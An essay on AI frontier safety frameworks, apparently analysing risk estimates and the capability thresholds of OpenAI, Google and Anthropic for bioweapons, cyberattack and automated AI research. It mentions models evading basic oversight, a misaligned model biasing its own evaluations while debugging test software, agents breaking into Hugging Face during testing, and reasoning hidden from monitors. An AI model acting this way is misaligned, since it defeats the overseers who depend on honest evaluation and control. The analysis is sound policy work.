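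The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, or from about a twelfth of the estimate to 22 times the estimate. The factor of ten in the invented example was therefore, if anything, too small. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave a median of 8,000 deaths, with a similarly wide range. The abstract on the website of GovAI, the research centre that published the report, gives lower figures than the report, but the difference is small compared with these ranges.

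The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey, which asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists in solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. In the second case, the estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

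By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk, enough to meet the 80% requirement in the invented example but not the 98% one. The measures include a law on DNA suppliers, which no AI company can pass by itself. There is also reason for caution about the survey, because most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Righetti also co-wrote the full study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), so the two sets of estimates aren't fully independent.

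Cybercrime is easier to model because it happens constantly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The scenarios range from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage from each success. The team first used threat reports and past cases to estimate these factors for attacks without AI, then estimated how they would change if AI could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. A simulation drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

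Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They gave their figures in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the full set of nine scenarios, the team used language models told to act as experts. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that expert judgment is needed because there is too little data on harm from AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants.

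The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. The estimated damage fell in the other two. The rationale was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates without AI. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than the language models' estimates, sometimes more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

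In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) examined what such estimates would imply for a release. They started from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, though the figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add roughly $68 billion in damage a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To bring this below $1 billion, a reference point they took from state laws, safeguards would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

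Most of the other inputs were the team's own assumptions, so the 1.5% is only an illustration. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about unrestricted public access, which exceeds the reference point even if they start from $100 billion. They also propose a capability threshold that does not depend on any dollar figure. Under it, a developer would strengthen safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network.

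For biological weapons, they decided that the evidence was too thin for a number. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from planning to release, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Most existing tests cover planning and some laboratory knowledge. Researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with stabilising a biological or chemical agent or spreading it. If attackers already get the planning right half the time, a model that makes their planning perfect can at most double the chance that an attack succeeds, and any further increase would have to come from stages that nobody tests well.

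Righetti faced the same gaps and filled them with judgment, which is one reason his range is so wide. Even the lower end of his estimate, more than a thousand deaths a year, is enough to justify some safeguards, but the range is far too wide to determine how strong they should be.

### What developers publish

No major developer appears to publish a numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm from its models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the 2025 policies of eight developers. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their limits mainly in words, and it found no safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

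Only xAI had numerical thresholds. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did not connect these limits on test scores to any threat scenario. A model that answers 4% of these questions could cause very different amounts of harm depending on which ones it answers and who asks them.

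The 2026 documents from the three largest developers still do not specify how much risk is tolerable. The numbers of deaths and dollars in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework define how severe a harm must be, but not how likely it may be. Google's wording comes closest. Its September 2025 thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google put no figure on that scale. Under EU rules, developers are now expected to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they can do so with a capability threshold.

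### Objections and replies

Critics of numerical limits often complain of false precision. Even nuclear engineers, who have decades of operating data, revise their risk estimates substantially. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, cites Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculation, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely. A company could present a similarly unreliable estimate as if it were a measurement.

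Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "high" and "moderate". Koessler and colleagues add that any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, even if it never writes that level down. Both are good reasons to publish estimates with their ranges. They don't justify using a central estimate to decide a release, and neither group suggests doing so.

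Rare events are a deeper problem because they happen too rarely for us to correct our estimates from experience. If a kind of attack hasn't happened in 50 years, its yearly chance is probably below about 6%. But the same record fits a chance of 1% or 1 in 10,000 almost equally well, and in the worked example that difference would determine the decision. Researchers can partly get around this by breaking an attack into steps and testing the steps they can, or by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. This improves the estimates for some steps, but not the estimate of how many people would attempt mass murder.

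Multiplying probability by severity does not work for human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. The expected harm is then infinite too, so no release could pass. A regulator could instead limit the probability of such an event directly, without multiplying it by severity.

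Another answer is to set "red lines", which forbid certain outcomes or capabilities outright. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes work on red lines that draws on humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Red lines remove the need to multiply probability by severity, but no safeguard is perfect, so someone still has to decide how small a chance of crossing one is acceptable.

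Unlike metal fatigue in an aircraft wing, attackers also adapt, and can look for another route if a developer blocks one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has two independent ways to get a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 19%, and closing one route reduces it only to 10%. An analyst who had modelled only the closed route would have expected the chance to fall to zero. Anterola and colleagues therefore include alternative routes in their biological model. They also warn that fully autonomous systems could make the number of attacks depend on the AI's abilities instead of the number of criminals, in which case past crime figures would be a poor guide.

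Terrorism researchers have argued for years about whether such calculations are appropriate at all. Righetti cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism that used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. The literature he reviews recommends simple models, a wide range of expert opinion and a qualitative discussion of the threat alongside the numbers. Such estimates also go out of date as attackers learn, so a developer would have to revise them regularly. Aviation regulators rarely need to revise their one-in-a-billion figure.

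A limit on harm doesn't account for benefits. The model that helps someone write an exploit can also help a company find and repair the flaw. Anterola and colleagues included no defensive benefit in their $68 billion figure. If AI offset all the damage from phishing and other common crime, about $18 billion would remain, still far above their reference point. Regulators can allow for benefits by setting a less strict limit, and maritime regulators have tried to do this systematically. They used aviation, which has good accident statistics, to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it tolerates, and measured that benefit by company revenue.

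That method would undervalue AI, because a scientific discovery may save many lives without earning the developer much money. It could also overvalue a profitable product that does little good. Koessler and colleagues accept that people will disagree about how to weigh harms against benefits, and about how cautious to be when both are uncertain. They reply that companies already make these trade-offs with each release, usually without saying how.

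## Writing a capability threshold

Whoever writes a capability threshold has to choose whom the model helps, what that person could do without it, which task counts, how much of the work people still do themselves, and how much harm would follow. The threshold should also say how much help is enough, but companies usually just use an adjective such as "meaningful". Because of these choices, two companies could run the same tests on the same model, get the same results, and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

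### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have two thresholds for these weapons, and Google's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. The wording below comes from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google's version 3.1 and Anthropic's version 3.4.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Task | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | Create "known biological or chemical threats" | Not stated |
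| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" | For the expert's weapon, comparable to a new CDC Class A agent |
| Google, Critical Capability Level | "low to medium resourced actors" | A world without generative AI | "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't describe | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
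| Google, Tracked Capability Level | The same actors | The same | The same | "significant but not severe harm" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Not stated | "create/obtain and deploy" the weapon | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "the best AI models as of 2023" | Everything from designing the agent to spreading it | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |

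(The CDC is the main US public health agency. OpenAI describes a Class A agent as one with high mortality that spreads easily.)

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons address nearly the same danger, but OpenAI's covers help with creating the weapon, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that could guide a biology graduate to a working pathogen and gave only poor advice on spreading it would reach OpenAI's High level but might fall short of Anthropic's threshold. Researchers have no agreed test for help with spreading an agent, so a developer would find it harder to show that a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

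Google describes attackers by their resources rather than their training. A virologist working alone with $20,000 has few resources but is not a novice. A model that helped only people like her could meet Google's threshold without reaching OpenAI's High level. Google also defines its threshold by expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they would do. If a new extremist group started trying to make such weapons, a model could meet the threshold without having changed. Google's threshold is therefore close to a risk threshold and equally hard to test.

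For novel weapons, Anthropic instead sets its threshold at a model that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. An assessor could test for this by listing what such a specialist contributes to a comparable but harmless project, then checking whether recent PhDs with the model can manage without the specialist.

In most of these thresholds, a person does the work and the model advises. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that completes the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. With such a model, the number of attacks would no longer depend on how many people can learn to do the work.

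None of these thresholds gives a number for how much help is enough. OpenAI requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", or help the person would not otherwise have had, and Anthropic refers to a model that can "significantly help". The Carnegie Endowment's example, a 10% chance of success, is arbitrary, but it is specific enough for two people to disagree about whether a model has reached it.

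### Cyberattack

OpenAI defines its High level for cyberattack without specifying an attacker. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to use tools to find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them "without human intervention". The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out, "given only a high level desired goal".

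The word "existing" in the High level is a problem because OpenAI doesn't say when the bottleneck must exist. If one model removes the bottleneck, the next has none left to remove, so a literal reader could conclude that the newer, stronger model falls below the threshold. OpenAI surely doesn't intend that, and could prevent the misreading by adding a date, as it does for biological weapons.

Plain summaries can also loosen a threshold. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it described a model that works "without a person guiding each step". The formal wording is "without human intervention". A model that needs a person's approval once an hour meets the first description but not the second. OpenAI may have wanted readable language, and the formal text still applies, but in a close case the choice of phrase could decide whether a model meets the threshold.

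A model meets Google's cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This is nearly circular, since it amounts to calling a model dangerous enough when it helps enough to cause severe harm. Any specific criteria must be in the scenarios and tests behind the threshold. Anthropic has published no cyber threshold.

### Automated AI research

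The companies measure AI that does AI research in two ways, by what the system can do and by how fast AI improves. Either kind of result is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's threshold.

| Threshold | Ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | None |
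| OpenAI, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | None | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because developers used the model |
| Google, automation level 1 | Does all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | None |
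| Anthropic | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | "double the rate of progress", with automated research as a plausible main cause |

The thresholds limit cost because a system that could replace a researcher only at a hundred times the salary would hardly speed up research. But the limits differ, so a system that cost three times as much as the staff it replaced would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

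A developer can observe the speed of progress more easily than it can judge whether an agent is "superhuman", but it learns the speed late. OpenAI calls its speed measure a lagging indicator and gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace. A company that waited three months to confirm that pace would have built about three more generations in the meantime. Anthropic reduces this problem by counting a doubling in the speed of progress that it observes or expects.

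Anthropic's phrase "double the rate of progress" is easy to misread, so the company explains it with an example. In a normal year, developers might use three times as much computation as the year before, and their algorithms might become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times the computation with the old algorithms. At double the rate, developers would make two years' progress in one. Because growth multiplies, the effective scaleup would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

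In general, if progress in a normal year is a factor of g, progress at k times the normal rate is

gᵏ

so 9² = 81. This shows why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Suppose, generously, that it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, while computation still grew 3-fold. The total would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold without extra computation, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal pace.

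OpenAI's Critical speed is much higher, at five times the normal rate. In the same example, a year at that pace would give an effective scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI requires only several months at that pace and measures generations of models instead of effective scale-up. Still, AI progress could double, which would meet Anthropic's condition, and remain far below OpenAI's Critical speed.

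### Why the baseline should stay fixed

Suppose novices have a 1% chance of making a weapon without AI, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.25. A company has promised to act if a model doubles the chance. If it compares each model with the previous one, it never has to act, because each increase is only 25%. After ten models the chance is 1.25¹⁰ times the original, or about 9.3%. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks has risen from one every five years to almost two a year. If the company had compared every model with the original 1%, it would have had to act at the fourth model.

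The same thing can happen between companies. If three rivals take turns releasing a model slightly more dangerous than the best one available, each can truthfully say it added little danger. Google fixes the baseline in its thresholds at a world without generative AI, but it also considers rivals' models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Rivals' releases can therefore affect the decision even when the threshold has a fixed baseline.

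The choice of baseline also changes the apparent size of the uplift. If, for example, the chance of success were 1% with the tools of 2021, 2% with the best AI of 2023 and 5% with a new model, the new model would make success five times as likely by OpenAI's baseline for novices (2021) and two and a half times as likely by Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons (2023). The earlier baseline is more cautious. Google gives no date for its baseline, so the other tools in it may keep improving.

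Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. Researchers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2021, and approximating it will get harder as AI spreads into search engines and ordinary software. Once models are well past a fixed threshold, it also no longer distinguishes between them, so a developer needs a higher one. OpenAI has a Critical level for this purpose, though its biological definition of that level doesn't specify a baseline.

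### Making a vague threshold testable

Consider the threshold "the model significantly helps attackers". Almost any model meets it, since even a spelling checker helps someone who writes phishing emails, and almost any developer could deny that its model does. A testable version for one kind of cyberattack might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> At least four in ten people with a computer science degree, but no training in breaking into systems, can use the model to disable patient records on a realistic copy of a regional hospital's network while a security team defends it. Each person has ten days, $1,000 of computing and at most eight hours of their own work. Under the same limits, fewer than one in twenty comparable people succeed with the security tools and openly published AI models of 2023.

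*The people* in the threshold are graduates without special training because such graduates far outnumber skilled hackers, many of whom could already succeed. If the threshold covered anyone, a model that saved an expert one hour would cross it.

*The baseline* is fixed to 2023, so it doesn't change as AI improves. It uses models that people can still download and run, which makes the comparison practical. Those models were weaker than the best hosted ones of that year, so the new model will look somewhat more dangerous than it would against the best AI of 2023. For a safety threshold, overstating the danger is better than understating it.

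*The task* is a complete attack with a result that anyone can check. A model can answer questions about hacking well and still fail when a defender changes a password halfway through an attack, so a quiz would be easier to run but would not be enough. The task includes defenders because success against an unguarded network is little evidence of success against a guarded one.

*The limit on human work* matters because the same success rate can mean a local crime or a national emergency, depending on how much work the model leaves to people. At eight hours per attack, one person working full time could attack about 250 hospitals a year and succeed at 100 of them. If each attack took ten full days of work, that person would succeed at about ten a year.

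*The scale of harm* follows from those figures. If an outage cost $10 million, one attacker would cause about $1 billion of damage a year. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company using it would have to expect several hundred such attackers or choose a more damaging task.

*The amount of help* is the gap between one in twenty and four in ten. A developer could defend a smaller gap, which would give earlier warning but also more false alarms. The developer should choose the gap before seeing the results.

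A precise threshold can miss a dangerous model, because a model might fail against the hospital and succeed against a water company. Anthropic had this problem with its early policy. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying they could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. In its current policy, the company says it still can't describe in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line. A developer could use both a general description to define the danger and a specific test. A model that met the test would count as dangerous unless the developer published a good reason to think otherwise.

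### Revising a threshold as models approach it

A developer learns most about a threshold when a model comes near it, because it doesn't have to settle the hard cases until then. That is also when a strict threshold burdens the developer most, so the timing of a revision doesn't show whether the developer is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment. It is more useful to check whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach, and whether the developer keeps the protections that the old one would have required.

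Google's revision of April 2026 is the easiest to judge, because it extended firm requirements to less dangerous models. Google added the lower level for weapons but not for cyberattack. It also replaced its exploratory approach to misalignment with a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use details of the model's own situation. Google set out how it would reduce the risk at this level and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording favours caution, since doubt is enough for a model to qualify. The requirements at these levels are lighter than at Google's critical levels, and don't include a safety case, which is a structured argument that the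 risk is acceptable. Still, for weapons, Google now has to examine models that it could previously have passed without further work.

Anthropic's revisions are harder to judge. In October 2024 the company downgraded its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt by themselves to a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. It no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had set, called for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

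In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower, entry-level threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The entry-level threshold is absent from version 3.4 and was probably removed in version 3.0.

Anthropic gave up a threshold it could no longer apply with confidence, but kept much of the work that crossing it would have required. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Under the current policy, its Risk Reports must also assess misaligned AI in high-stakes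 settings.

The remaining threshold for AI research then changed twice in about three months. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, of 2 April, Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double, as the 27-fold example shows. Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification, though it also mentioned "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

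Version 3.4, of 8 July, also clarified that AI tools do not cross the threshold by doubling the rate of progress if they only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress, since 3² = 9, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and argues that in such cases there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

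That reasoning is sound as long as the slowdown lasts. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended, progress could speed up suddenly without any new ability in the models. Anthropic's other condition, full replacement of its researchers, would still apply, but AI could do much of the research before then.

Both changes excluded a looser reading of the threshold, and other duties depend on it. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model beyond the threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version, so each change can postpone that review. As a partial safeguard, version 3.2 and later allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, to request an outside review at any time. The changes look like honest attempts to define something difficult, but they made the threshold harder to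 reach just as models were approaching it.

In version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It didn't explain in the changelog what was wrong with the earlier wording or whether the new wording is stricter. It does publish a marked-up comparison of the two versions, and its board must approve changes to the policy. Anthropic could remove more of the doubt by judging the first model after each revision under both the old and new wording, and publishing both results.

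### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept only the top two of its four original levels, High and Critical. OpenAI describes High as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could create unprecedented ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, while High now describes what a model can do before them. A capable model with strong safeguards could in principle be released under either version. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, which is a clearer loosening. The new version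 also loses some useful detail, since a model just below High now has the same official status as a harmless one.

For each Critical threshold, the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. This omission became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By then the model was already in development, a situation that setting thresholds early is supposed to prevent.

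However, OpenAI did not change the threshold to keep Astra below it. Its announcement repeated the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word. The company also paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. This is good evidence that companies do not always redefine a threshold when it becomes burdensome.

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was doing this because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical levels. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios, but the self-improvement levels must be newer because they mention OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment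 and better suit future models.

The new version appears not to have come out by 1 December 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for each stage of development but apparently did not announce new High or Critical levels. The April 2025 wording therefore seems to still apply.

There is a strong case that the framework needs correcting. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing ran on a model that OpenAI had not placed at Critical, since Astra, the first model at that level, was not involved. The framework reserves its full requirement for safeguards during development for Critical models. At the High level for cyberattack, it requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal use. That a model below the top threshold caused harm suggests that OpenAI had set the threshold too high or attached too few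 protections to the level below. A rewrite that extended the full protections to less capable models would correct this. One that raised the Critical threshold, or replaced the halt with a promise to manage the risk, would weaken the framework. Outsiders can't judge which kind of rewrite it is until they see the text.

The capability limits OpenAI has proposed for the whole industry would work differently. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This threshold isn't defined by a particular attacker or task. A model could cross it without becoming more capable, for example if a change in training made its reasoning harder for monitors to follow. The threshold therefore suits the risk of losing control of a model better than the risk of misuse.

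OpenAI also wants the limits to rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. This differs from comparing each model with the last, because better monitoring makes a given ability safer. But it works only if someone measures the improvement in monitoring separately and can check the result. OpenAI would use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to measure capability. InfoCom reports that the published perplexity values come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

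## Judging whether a model has reached a threshold

A capability threshold describes an effect in the world, such as a model enabling a novice to make a pathogen they couldn't otherwise make. Developers can't safely observe that effect, so they test a proxy, something easier to measure that they expect to go along with it. The biology questions and harmless laboratory tasks in the Carnegie Endowment's example are proxies.

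A model can do well on a proxy test without having much of the effect that the test stands in for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Every model tested beat the human average of 40%, even GPT-4o, which was then more than a year old. But a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand, and the questions test none of these steps.

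### From cheap tests to trials with people

Developers usually start with automated tests, because they can run them on every version of a model. A low score can rule the capability out, but a high score only means that the developer has to look further.

Anthropic set two cutoffs for one test of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The model has to plan how to obtain and make a virus, including the laboratory steps. A score below 50% counts as ruling out that the model has reached the company's threshold for known weapons, a score above 80% counts as evidence that it has, and anything in between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on influenza and 90% on a SARS coronavirus. Two older and generally weaker Claude models had scored higher on influenza, which suggests that differences of several points don't mean much. Anthropic doesn't rely on any one of these scores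 alone to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

Once models pass nearly all of a test, the test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's automated tests for its higher weapons threshold, which concerns help to state programmes, had reached that point by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on experts and on trials with people.

More than a dozen specialists tried to get help from Opus 4.6 at each stage, from the first idea to spreading the agent. They found it useful for reading the literature and brainstorming, but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. Unlike an automated test, an expert can follow up a strange answer and judge whether a plan would work. Experts are less reliable at judging what a novice could do with the same answers, because they notice errors that a novice would miss.

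Outside evaluators are independent of the developer and sometimes know things it doesn't. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, to eight people at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. During two other tests, however, the agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio was testing a product still in development, so those low scores are weak evidence about the version OpenAI released.

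Trials with people come closest to testing the threshold itself, because they measure what someone achieves with the model. In one of Anthropic's trials, PhD-level experts had to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have treated fewer than 1.8 as a warning sign. It had lowered this limit from 4.5, which made the warning harder to trigger, but 6.6 errors would not have triggered it at either level. A group with the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors, averaging 5.6, but had four days instead of three. The trial was still a proxy, because nobody in either group had to make anything.

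### Why developers treat results as a lower bound

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. The same model therefore looked capable of just under a working day's worth of expert work with one scaffold and more than a working week's worth with the other.

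If outsiders build a better scaffold after release, the developer's tests will have understated what the model can do. This is why OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". Developers try to narrow the gap by testing "helpful-only" versions, which haven't had the usual training to refuse requests. Anthropic also counts the highest score that any version of the model reached during training.

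Scores can also be too high, so "lower bound" isn't quite accurate. A model with web access may find a test's answers online, and OpenAI warns that such a score overstates the model's own ability. A newer problem is that a misaligned model could influence its own results if it helps debug the software that tests it. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 this way under time pressure. The company acknowledged the risk but found no sign of dangerous goals in the model.

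Google deals with the uncertainty by setting an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level, which should flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test score of 80 corresponds to the level, scores rise by 5 points a month, and Google assesses models every four months. The alert threshold should then be 60. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, Google would have to lower the alert threshold to 40 or test every two months, and its framework allows for either.

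This buffer also has to cover elicitation, since Google accepts that others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. But Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so in that area it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If Google thinks the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be easier than the real task, but Google could also do it to get rid of an unwelcome alert. Outsiders could tell which reason applied only if Google published its reasoning.

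### How often a test misleads

An invented example shows how far a decent test can mislead. Suppose that one model in five has a dangerous capability. The test flags 90% of the models that have it, and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Lacks the capability | 240 | 560 | 800 |
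| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 models the test flags, 180 (43%) have the capability. Most flags are therefore false alarms, even though the test catches 90% of the models that have it. Of the 580 models the test doesn't flag, 20 (about 3%) have the capability.

These figures depend heavily on how common the capability is. If half of all models had it, 75% of the models flagged by the same test would be dangerous, as would 12.5% of those it didn't flag. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence that a model is safe as models improve, even if the test stays the same.

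A developer could run a second, more expensive test on the 420 flagged models. Say that it flags 90% of those with the capability and only 10% of those without. It would flag 186 models, of which 162, or 87%, really have the capability. But it would also clear 18 dangerous models, on top of the 20 that the first test missed. A developer that waits for both tests before acting avoids most false alarms and nearly doubles its misses, from 10% of dangerous models to 19%. (This assumes that the two tests make independent errors. They may not, for instance if the testers use the same weak scaffold in both.)

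Nobody knows the error rates of these tests. To measure them, a developer would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and no such set exists.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on how far the biological proxies differ from physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

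For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

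The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.
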